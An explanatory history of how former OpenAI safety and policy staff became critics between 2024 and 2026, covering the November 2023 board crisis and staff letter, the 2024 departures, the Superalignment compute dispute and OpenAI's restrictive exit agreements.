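# How former OpenAI safety staff became an organized group, 2024 to 2026

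## OpenAI's nonprofit structure, staff equity and the employee letter of November 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and a nonprofit still controls its business. Since 2024 a number of former employees, mostly from safety and policy, have criticized the company in public, often together. They have signed open letters, shared a lawyer and filed papers in court about who should control OpenAI. Many of their arguments rest on promises from the company's early years. Their history as a group begins in November 2023, however, when almost the entire staff, including future critics, sided with Altman against the board whose job was to enforce those promises.

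### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that surpasses humans at many tasks, benefits all of humanity. Altman testified in May 2026 that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). He was testifying in Oakland, California, at a trial over Musk's claim that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose. Much of what outsiders know about the events of 2023 comes from testimony in that trial.

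OpenAI's research needed more money than donations brought in. Musk gave roughly $38 million of the $1 billion he had first pledged, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) describes weeks of talks in August and September 2017 in which the founders considered a series of schemes for raising capital and agreed on none. Musk left the board in February 2018. The founders wanted a profit-making entity to attract top talent and raise large sums, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), and in 2019 OpenAI set one up under the nonprofit. Investors could put money into it, and employees could own a stake. The nonprofit's board kept the power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and its duty was to the mission.

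David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, told the jury that a for-profit company legally pursues profits for its owners, while a nonprofit corporation has no owners and pursues a mission. If a nonprofit's board finds that the chief executive is not advancing the mission, he said, it may properly dismiss that person (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

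The lack of owners also explains why state attorneys general keep appearing in OpenAI's history. Unlike an ordinary company, a charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors, and the members of the public it is supposed to benefit usually have no right to sue either. State law therefore makes the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, responsible for overseeing charities. The attorney general can investigate a charity, take it to court for misusing its assets and object when it wants to transfer them. This role falls to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates.

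OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a share in the value of the business arm. Employees earn such equity over time, and the part they have already earned is vested. Turning it into cash was harder, because OpenAI was a private company and staff could not sell on a stock exchange. They waited for tender offers, organized sales in which investors buy from employees at a set price. One was under way in November 2023 at a valuation of $86 billion, Fortune (2023) reported. At that price a stake of one hundredth of one percent would have come to $8.6 million. (Staff who left in 2024 found that their exit agreements could put even vested equity at risk.)

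The safety staff did several kinds of work. Steven Adler joined in December 2020, when the company had about 180 people. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he first worked out with other teams what customers could use the models for, and improved the filters that catch forbidden output. Later, he and Rosie Campbell led tests for dangerous capabilities. Two teams worked on longer-term problems. Superalignment sought ways to keep AI in line with human values and under human control. AGI Readiness studied the risks that AGI would bring, including the concentration of power in a few companies. OpenAI dissolved both teams during 2024.

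When Adler joined OpenAI, new staff learned that it was a research lab with a product arm, whose purpose was to fund the nonprofit's mission. About halfway through Adler's time there, a speaker opened a safety off-site by saying that OpenAI was not just a product company but also a research lab. Adler counted about four people, out of the 60 or 70 in the room, who had worked at OpenAI before it had a commercial business. The company grew from about 180 people at the end of 2020 to about 770 in November 2023, so at least three quarters of its staff by then had joined when it already sold a product and paid in equity.

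### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board then had six members. Altman, Brockman and chief scientist Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. These three and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives the date of the vote as 16 November.

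The board announced the decision on Friday 17 November. It said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board had also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned as president within hours. Several other important employees left the same day, and Microsoft, which had committed some $13 billion to the company, seemed as surprised as everyone else, according to Fortune (2023).

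Toner explained the board's actions in May 2024 on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman never told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that on several occasions he gave it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In October 2023, she said, two executives brought the directors complaints about Altman, with screenshots. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Altman rejected this portrayal in his testimony and called himself honest and trustworthy.

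The staff knew none of this at the time. Toner said that the directors had told almost nobody in advance, apart from their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. The directors stayed quiet afterwards too. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and threatened to quit if they did neither.

On Sunday night the board chose a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory, and Microsoft promised jobs to any OpenAI employees who wanted to join them. OpenAI's staff worked for a subsidiary of the nonprofit and had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. They could leave, but anyone who left alone would give up their salary,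 their colleagues and probably some of their equity. Microsoft's offer gave them much more leverage, because they could now threaten to leave together and work under Altman at Microsoft.

The letter to the board began circulating on Monday 20 November. The signers wrote that the directors had "undermined our mission and company" by the way they dismissed Altman and removed Brockman. They demanded that the whole board resign, that both men return and, as Mobile World Live reported, that Bret Taylor and Will Hurd be appointed as new independent directors. Otherwise they would quit "imminently" for Microsoft. According to the signers, the directors had told the company's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." That statement is defensible for a nonprofit board, whose duty is to the mission and for which the business is a means to it, but to employees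 it sounded like a readiness to throw away their work.

That same morning Murati and several other employees posted one sentence on X: "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* recorded the slogan. It was also a fair description of the staff's leverage, because the nonprofit had legal control of the business, but most of the business's value depended on employees who could quit.

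Published counts of the signers differ because people kept signing all day. The journalist Kara Swisher reported 505 names early on. FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* gave more than 500 out of roughly 770 employees, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* gave more than 700, or over nine tenths of the staff. The highest figure, 747 out of 770 (97 percent) by the end of Monday, comes from a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), which cited unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. The Associated Press had a copy of the letter but could not independently confirm that every signature was an employee's, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

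After publicly apologizing for his part in the dismissal, Sutskever, a board member, also signed the letter demanding that the board resign.

The directors held out through Monday and, according to The Irish Times, were prepared to test whether employees would really leave. Investors were looking into legal action against them. The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. The staff did not get everything they asked for in their letter. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and Taylor became its chair, but D'Angelo stayed, the third seat went to the economist Larry Summers instead of Hurd, and neither Altman nor Brockman was on the new initial board. In a message that OpenAI published, Altman told employees that "we didn't lose a single employee." He also thanked a list of leaders by first name, including "Jan" and "Miles," almost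 certainly Jan Leike, who helped lead Superalignment, and Miles Brundage, who later advised the company on AGI readiness. Leike and Brundage both left within a year.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened, and the review ended in March 2024. In its summary, OpenAI reported a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, and said that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and its reasons. The review found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal," according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. The old board had the authority to remove Altman, but it lost because nearly all of OpenAI's employees were ready to say they would leave.

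### Why nearly everyone signed

It is unusual for 97 percent of a company's employees to sign a letter, and OpenAI's might have been expected to split because so many had joined for its charitable mission. Several explanations are possible, but they are hard to tell apart because most of them predict that an employee would sign.

The board's silence strengthened all the other reasons to sign. Employees knew that a chief executive who had led the company to enormous success was gone, and the only explanation they had was one sentence about candor. They had not seen any of the directors' evidence. They also did not know that some of the doubts about Altman came from the top of the company. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Murati had expressed concerns about him to board members and, with Toner and Sutskever, had begun to document his conduct. She then signed the letter, and an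 engineer who saw her name on it would naturally have taken it as evidence that the executives closest to Altman trusted him.

McCauley said in a video deposition, which the jury saw in May 2026, that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup." Her account is second-hand, since she was not on the calls, and she had voted to dismiss Altman. It does fit Toner's recollection of the message inside the company, that either Altman would return at once with a new board of his choosing or the company would be destroyed. Toner said that there were other options and that the eventual deal was neither of these, but she did not blame people for believing the message. She could see why the prospect of the company's destruction "got a lot of people to fall in line," and said the directors did not want the company to fall apart either.

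Fear of collapse is the best-supported motive, because people have given it as their reason under oath. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal because of long-standing doubts about Altman's truthfulness and management style, and he did not tell the court that those doubts had gone away. He changed sides after Microsoft had offered to hire the staff and most of them were threatening to quit. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). Nadella testified that he made the offer to prevent a wholesale implosion of OpenAI and protect Microsoft's investment, according to California Insider. But the offer also made the threat of a mass exit believable, and that threat was what made collapse look likely.

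Longer-serving employees remembered an earlier wave of departures. Around the end of 2020, about seven people left OpenAI to found the rival company Anthropic, and others kept following them for two or three months. Adler remembers "a moment of freefall" in which nobody knew how many more would go or whether OpenAI could continue to build its systems. He said people at the company referred back to that time in later crises. In 2020 the leadership had worked to hold the staff together by reaffirming the nonprofit and its mission, but in 2023 the nonprofit's board seemed to be pulling the company apart.

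Staff also had a financial motive. A tender offer at $86 billion would have made many employees rich within months, and investors seemed unlikely to pay that price for a company without its chief executive or most of its researchers. Toner mentioned the sale as one of several motives. *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, a DailyAI article relaying Business Insider's reporting, cites an employee who said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that staff stood to lose millions of dollars and their equity. It also quotes a former employee, still in touch with the staff, who called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked." Wccftech, drawing on the same reporting, wrote that most of the staff did not want to work at Microsoft, where they expected to lose significant perks. If these accounts are right, the letter is much better evidence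 of how many employees wanted the board to think they would leave than of how many would have left.

The financial explanation for the letter can't be tested separately from the fear that OpenAI would collapse. Equity in a ruined company is worth nothing, so employees who cared only about the tender offer and those who cared only about the mission both had reason to keep OpenAI intact. The direct evidence for greed comes from anonymous quotations, and the direct evidence for fear comes from named people who had reputations to protect when they testified. The tender offer very likely mattered, but how many signatures it accounts for is unknown.

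Signing also became easier to justify as more employees signed. An employee who preferred to stay at OpenAI under the new leadership could reasonably plan to do so when 50 colleagues were threatening to leave. Once 500 were, the company might have no customers or investors by Christmas, and the employee's equity would be worth little whether or not they signed. Signing then had no downside and might help bring everyone back. Refusing was risky because, if Altman returned, the few who had not signed would be easy to identify.

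Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign the employee letter, according to Wccftech, and The Irish Times reported that staff pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change his position. Toner said employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were "really afraid" of what might happen to them if they opposed his return and he came back anyway. She is hardly a neutral witness, and most of the employees she described have not given their own accounts. Adler has said more generally that one of the biggest obstacles to employees speaking up is that they do not know what their colleagues really think.

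Altman's message to the staff suggests that they acted out of loyalty. "You stood firm for each other, this company, and our mission," he wrote. Some of that loyalty was surely real. According to Bloomberg Government, Altman testified in 2026 that in the early days he had given employees equity interests of his own worth several times the $3.75 million he put into the nonprofit. On the Monday of the letter, Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed it, posted that everyone at OpenAI was united. But that week's slogan was about OpenAI's people and did not mention its chief executive. Toner also thought that many employees acted out of love for their team and their work. Loyalty to colleagues would explain most of what is on record, and employees could have felt it even if they had a low opinion of Altman.

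### The later critics and the letter

Rosie Campbell is the clearest case of someone who signed the letter and later became a critic. She worked on AI safety at OpenAI in November 2023, was on the AGI Readiness team in 2024, and left when OpenAI dissolved it. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in May 2026, and she told the jury that she had signed the letter for Altman's reinstatement. She feared that without him, OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought was even less likely to devote itself to safety. According to a courtroom report carried by SarkariForms, she said his return seemed at the time to be "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate."

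Campbell gave this explanation two and a half years later, as a witness for the side suing Altman, and she may have remembered her motives as simpler than they were. Her reasoning still makes sense. A safety researcher in November 2023 was choosing between OpenAI under Altman, which would keep its controlling nonprofit but lose two safety-minded directors, and a Microsoft subsidiary with no nonprofit. Someone who put safety first could consistently sign the letter supporting Altman that Monday and object a year later to how he ran the company. Campbell began to worry soon after his return that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

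Sutskever's case is similar, except that he had far more information. He signed the letter even though he had written the memo and cast a vote. He left OpenAI in May 2024.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, did not sign. thezvi reports in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner agreed the directors should have resigned but objected to details of the letter, above all that it did not also call for the new board to be independent. He also said that there had been pressure to sign. The objection about independence is a little puzzling, since the signers did ask for Taylor and Hurd as independent directors. Perhaps he wanted a guarantee that covered the whole board, or one that kept Altman from choosing it. Either way, his concern was valid, because a board that staff and investors had installed to bring back a chief executive would find it awkward to dismiss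 him again.

There is less evidence about whether most of the other former staff who appear later in this history signed the letter. Copies listing the signatories circulated while people were still signing, so a name's absence from an early copy proves very little. Only 23 employees were missing from the final count, so many of the later critics probably signed. That would not be evidence that they later changed their minds about Altman, since Campbell's and Sutskever's testimony shows that people could sign while doubting him. Aschenbrenner refused to sign even though he thought the board should go.

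### An anonymous letter from former employees

On Tuesday, 21 November, Musk posted a link to a very different letter, addressed to OpenAI's board. Its writers described themselves as former employees with deep concerns about allegations of misconduct against Altman. The original soon disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, but The Sociable, in *Elon Musk Reveals Letter Exposing Allegations Against Sam Altman* (2023), and other outlets had reprinted the text.

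Most of the accusations were impossible for an outsider to check. The authors alleged "a disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation" by Altman and Brockman. They wrote that Altman had delayed reports on secret projects, which then failed to meet his timelines, and had authorized surveillance of key employees, including Sutskever. They also wrote that the company got rid of people who objected, calling them "bad culture fits." They accused Brockman of using discriminatory language toward a colleague who was undergoing a gender transition. Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Employees Allege "Deceit and Manipulation" by Sam Altman* summarizes these accusations, along with a complaint that dissent was systematically silenced.

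The letter closes with an e-mail address and an invitation for other former employees to write in. The writers, who signed as "Concerned Former OpenAI Employees," guaranteed everyone's anonymity in their internal deliberations and public statements, and promised further updates. These lines survive in a copy reposted by the Lemmy user ☆ Yσɠƚԋσʂ ☆. Taken at face value, they were an attempt to turn scattered former staff into a group, half a year before any of them put their names to a joint letter.

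There are reasons to doubt the anonymous letter. Gizmodo described it as "supposedly written by" former employees, and its authorship remains unconfirmed. It said that some of Altman's alleged misconduct was "motivated by his grudge against Elon," and it reached the public through Musk, who had started a competing AI company that same year. The letter could still be authentic, since people with a real grievance and fear of retaliation would also have written anonymously. Several of its themes, such as Altman's candor and the treatment of dissenters, match what Toner and Sutskever later said under their own names, but this is weak evidence because those themes were already in the news that week.

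Readers sometimes confuse this letter with one that OpenAI researchers reportedly sent to the board before the dismissal. Reuters, in a story reposted as Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), cited two unnamed people who said the researchers had warned of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The sources called it a key development ahead of Altman's removal. Toner has rejected that claim, calling reports that a breakthrough known as "Q*" influenced the board "totally false" in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. Her denial does not address whether researchers wrote to the board.

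## The safety staff who left in 2024

William Saunders, a researcher on the Superalignment team, resigned on 15 February 2024, less than three months after Altman's return. He announced it in an online post that described some of his work but gave no reason for leaving. When someone asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment." By the end of the year, many of the best-known people in OpenAI's safety and policy work had also left, one at a time and with very different opinions of the company.

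| Name | Left in 2024 | Work at OpenAI | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | 15 February | Superalignment | Wrote to a California senator about AI law in August |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April | Governance research | Ran the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Spring, reportedly dismissed | Superalignment | Argued that democracies must win the AI race |
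| Pavel Izmailov | Spring, reportedly dismissed | Superalignment | |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Spring | Policy and legal work | Research director, Institute for Law & AI |
| Ilya Sutskever | May | Chief scientist, co-head of Superalignment | Founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | May | Co-head of Superalignment | Anthropic |
| Gretchen Krueger | Spring | Policy research | Fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center |
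| Miles Brundage | October | Head of AGI Readiness | Founded a nonprofit for AI audits |
| Richard Ngo | Autumn | Governance research | Independent research |
| Rosie Campbell | Autumn | AGI Readiness | Took a break before choosing another job |
| Steven Adler | Autumn | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Later helped found a watchdog organization |

Unlike Saunders, Kokotajlo explained why he left, telling the news site Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI." According to Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), he had started to consider leaving before the board crisis, and the removal of three directors who focused on AGI safety convinced him to go. He also refused to sign the company's exit agreement.

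Aschenbrenner and Izmailov did not leave by choice. Fortune (2024) wrote that OpenAI had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information. Lists of departing safety researchers usually include both men, but their dismissals are not evidence that they had lost confidence in OpenAI.

Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o. In his farewell post he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial." Within hours Leike, who ran Superalignment with him, posted only "I resigned." He gave his reasons on Friday, writing that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

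The two heads of the team said very different things when they left, and the difference is hard to interpret. OpenAI's exit agreement at the time included a non-disparagement clause, so a departing employee's praise or silence is weak evidence that they were content.

### The promise of computing power and the end of Superalignment

Leike's most specific complaint was about compute, the computing power that researchers need to train and test AI models. When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got close to that much. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or vested equity.

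OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budgets. The sources told Kahn that leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among the executives who took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions. In December 2023 the team published experiments on whether a weaker AI model could control a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

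Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what it promised. One source said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent in 2026, on the oldest hardware. If that is right, OpenAI fell well short of 5 percent a year but could still have claimed that it planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year. That defense became very weak once it dissolved the team after ten months, unless other safety researchers received the rest. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, it would have been less generous than it sounded, because the promise covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company was buying more all the time.

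The sources also disagreed about when the trouble began. Five backed Leike and said that access to compute got worse after the fight over Altman in November 2023. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true, because Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return, which left the team without the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its share. But if the shortage began before November, it can't have started as punishment for his vote to remove Altman.

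Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They emphasized rigorous testing of models in development, while Superalignment had worked on methods for controlling much stronger future models. So the disagreement was about method as well as resources.

After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the roughly 25 people left on Superalignment that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. The same month, it announced a safety and security committee to make recommendations on critical decisions. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some former members could continue similar projects on their new teams. However, they no longer had a team with its own leaders and a publicly promised share of the company's compute.

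### How many people left

Vox counted at least seven AGI safety staff who left OpenAI between November 2023 and May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. The seven were Sutskever, Leike, O'Keefe, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov.

In August 2024 Kokotajlo gave a larger estimate, telling Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. Goldman's article names eight researchers who had left since the spring, among them Jeffrey Wu, Collin Burns and the co-founder John Schulman. Adding Sutskever, Leike, Saunders, Kokotajlo and the two dismissed researchers makes 14, the difference between Kokotajlo's two figures. He did not publish a list, and the match may be partly luck, but he seems to have been counting people he knew.

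This was one former employee's estimate, made four months after he had left, and it used a narrow definition of safety work. The Superalignment team alone had about 25 members in May, without its two leaders, so a total of 30 can include few people from other teams. It excludes the many people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. Kokotajlo's figures come to 47 percent of this small specialist group, but later accounts were less careful. In October Fortune (2024) wrote that around half of the company's "safety-focused staff" had left, and *End of an Era*, in the newsletter Obsolete, put the departures at more than half of those working on AGI safety.

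OpenAI did not dispute the numbers. It gave no comment at first, but a day later a spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record, trusted its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate about AI risks was crucial.

How much the departures matter also depends on how near AGI is. Goldman cites the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who thought AGI was decades away and fears about it were overblown. If they are right, OpenAI could lose such specialists with little harm to the public. Kokotajlo believed the company was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what they could publish.

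Kokotajlo said the departures had "not been like a coordinated thing" and that he thought it was "just people sort of individually giving up." In November 2023 more than 700 employees had threatened to leave together, and the board gave way within days. Fourteen specialists who left separately over half a year had no such leverage. They made up less than 2 percent of the November 2023 workforce, and OpenAI was hiring quickly, reaching about 1,700 employees by October 2024.

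### The end of AGI Readiness

Brundage's departure in October was much friendlier than Leike's. He had been at OpenAI for more than six years and called advising its executives and board on AGI readiness essentially his dream job. He explained in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he wanted more time for questions that concern the whole industry and more freedom to publish. He accepted that a company may reasonably restrict what its researchers publish, and had helped write OpenAI's own rules, but the constraints had become too much for him. He was also concerned about bias, and thought people were right to be suspicious of policy proposals from someone with a financial interest in an AI company.

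Brundage also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He thought OpenAI's leaders would probably not find this controversial, and he still recommended the company to most people considering working there. Obsolete suggests that he may have held back. A safety researcher who condemns a company on leaving puts public pressure on it but may also discourage other careful people from joining, which would do more harm than good if the culture can still improve. This reading can't be checked, although Brundage did stress how much depends on the people inside. By March 2025 he was criticizing OpenAI openly. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported his complaint about how the company now described its cautious release of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

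OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team as Brundage left. The team's economic researchers moved to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and its other members joined various teams. Some of its projects went to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later broke up that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere.

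Campbell decided to leave because of the closure. She had joined in mid-2021 and worked closely with Brundage, and she told colleagues in her farewell message that she could not see a place to continue her kind of work inside the company. Changes over the previous year and "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture" had also unsettled her. Ngo later wrote in an online discussion that he had left partly because he found OpenAI's leadership untrustworthy, and that bad safety policies had not been a significant factor.

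Some of the people who left in autumn had been firmer supporters of Altman a year earlier. Brundage was one of the first to sign the November 2023 staff letter, according to Obsolete, and Campbell signed it too. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* checked a copy with 702 signatures and did not find Leike, Aschenbrenner, Saunders, Kokotajlo or O'Keefe. Any of them except Aschenbrenner may have signed later. But only about one employee in eleven was missing from that copy, compared with five of the seven people Vox counted, and that difference is unlikely to be chance. Several of those who left first probably had doubts before that week was over.

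### Critics, competitors and people who had left years before

Of the twelve people in the table, Leike and Kokotajlo criticized OpenAI most plainly when they left. Saunders and Brundage criticized it later. O'Keefe moved to a research institute without a public quarrel. Two of the most senior people who left, Leike and Schulman, went to Anthropic, and Sutskever started a competitor. Because Leike joined a competitor, OpenAI's defenders can more easily discount his complaints. But he published them before he took the new job, and Kahn's sources supported much of what he wrote about compute.

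Only some of the people behind the later campaigns came from this list. Ten former employees signed *Not for Private Gain* (2025), the open letter asking two attorneys general to stop OpenAI's restructuring. They included Kokotajlo, Krueger and Adler, but not Leike, Schulman, Sutskever or any of the other seven researchers named in Goldman's article. Three of the ten had left before 2024. Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and Nisan Stiennon from 2018 to 2020. Page Hedley worked there briefly, before either of them had been there long.

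Published accounts disagree about Hedley's dates at OpenAI. The best evidence is Hedley's signature line on the letter, which gives 2017 to 2018. TechRepublic's *AI Experts Warn Against OpenAI's For-Profit Pivot* describes the job as policy and ethics adviser. The Org's *Page Hedley* lists later work on forecasting and AI policy, including at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Forecasting Research Institute.

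Hedley therefore left before OpenAI created its business arm in 2019 and four years before Kokotajlo arrived, so the two were never colleagues there. Hedley told the Associated Press of a worry about who would own and control AGI, and could hardly have been reacting to Altman's return or to the treatment of Superalignment. Stiennon argued similarly, in a statement that NBC DFW carried, that OpenAI deserved credit for being under a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, and that this duty ruled out giving up control.

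Daniel Ziegler, an engineer at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021, helped organize the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, which asked for protections for employees who speak up. He told the Associated Press that he had not been afraid to speak up inside the company when he worked there. Early employees like him had no recent disputes with their managers, and they remembered how OpenAI had described itself before ChatGPT's commercial success.

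### The earlier departure that produced Anthropic

OpenAI had lost a group of safety-minded staff before. Dario and Daniela Amodei started Anthropic in 2021 with nine other former employees, by Gizmodo's count. Obsolete relays a report that they had first tried to push Altman out over safety concerns, but Anthropic officially disputes this. The founders left OpenAI within a short time of each other and did not campaign publicly about how it was governed.

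A company suited Anthropic's founders because it gave them models to study and a way to influence the industry by competing in it. Public attacks on OpenAI would have looked like marketing. By 2024, researchers who wanted to work this way could join Anthropic instead of starting a company. The policy and governance staff had less reason to join another AI company. Brundage's complaints about publishing limits and financial bias would have applied there too, and he wanted to be one of the "industry-independent voices" he thought the policy debate lacked. He went on to found AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI models, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

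The safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024 had no shared plan, and on some large questions they wanted opposite things. Aschenbrenner argued that democracies had to beat China to superhuman AI. Brundage wanted Western countries to cooperate with China instead, because he thought that treating AI as a race would make an attack on Taiwan more likely and encourage companies to cut corners on safety.

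## The exit agreements and how OpenAI withdrew them

Employees who resigned from OpenAI in early 2024 received a letter about their departure and a contract called a General Release. Former employees gave copies to the news site Vox that May, and the terms largely explain why people who resigned that spring said so little publicly.

### What a departing employee had to sign

The letter from OpenAI covered equity, final pay, health insurance and the return of laptops. Staff held their equity as units in Aestas, a company OpenAI had set up for the purpose. Units stopped vesting on the last day of employment, and people with vested units had to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units." Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, signed the letter.

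OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract that governed the units, set the penalty for missing the deadline. The company would cut the person's holding to zero, including vested units, and could demand back any money it had paid on them since the person left.

A release of claims is a promise not to sue over anything that happened up to the day of signing. Employers often ask for one and usually offer severance pay in return. People who signed OpenAI's version gave up both the claims they knew about and those they had yet to discover, including fraud, retaliation and whistleblowing claims. They also agreed to settle later disputes in private arbitration in San Francisco. In return, they kept only the vested units they had already earned.

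The contract covered more than legal claims. Signers promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. The promise also protected OpenAI's officers, directors, employees and investors. It had no end date and covered true statements, since accurate criticism can still be disparaging. Signers also promised not to interfere with the company's relationships with staff, suppliers or investors.

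Signers also had to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever." They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant, a spouse or partner, their parents and their children, but were liable if any of these people talked. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover damages, its legal fees and the equity.

The letter allowed 60 days, but the General Release became void unless the employee signed it within seven. According to Vox, one former employee asked for an extra week and a second asked for two. OpenAI representatives answered that the company required a signature within seven days and that not signing "could impact your equity." Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual." Lawrence Lessig, who later advised former staff, argued that vested equity counts as wages.

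A departing employee with a good lawyer might have noticed that the Aestas agreement required only a release of claims and did not mention disparagement. But the agreement let the company decide the "form and substance" of the release, and OpenAI used this to add a lifelong promise not to disparage the company to an otherwise routine document. The employee could have offered to sign a plain release and argued that this was enough to keep the units. To do so, they would have had to find a lawyer and have them read a contract of more than 50 pages within a week.

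Most people signed. Vox describes one who refused and took legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead wrote in new papers that anyone who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events." He would still own the units, but without tender offers he might have to wait many years for any money.

This threat had a firmer legal basis, because the Aestas agreement let the company decide who could take part in a tender offer. OpenAI could also make this threat and still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

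### How the terms kept former staff apart

Suppose two researchers with serious doubts about OpenAI's leadership left a month apart, and both signed the exit agreement. They could tell only a short list of people about it, which did not include former colleagues. Each would see the other say nothing, or something polite, and might reasonably conclude that the other had left on good terms. So the uncertainty about colleagues' real views that Adler described among employees continued after people left.

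They could not easily explain their silence either. Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it. The published version mentions only its "terms," but anyone who says "I am not allowed to criticize OpenAI" has disclosed one of them. Outsiders could not tell whether Saunders said "no comment" in February because of a contract or because he preferred not to talk.

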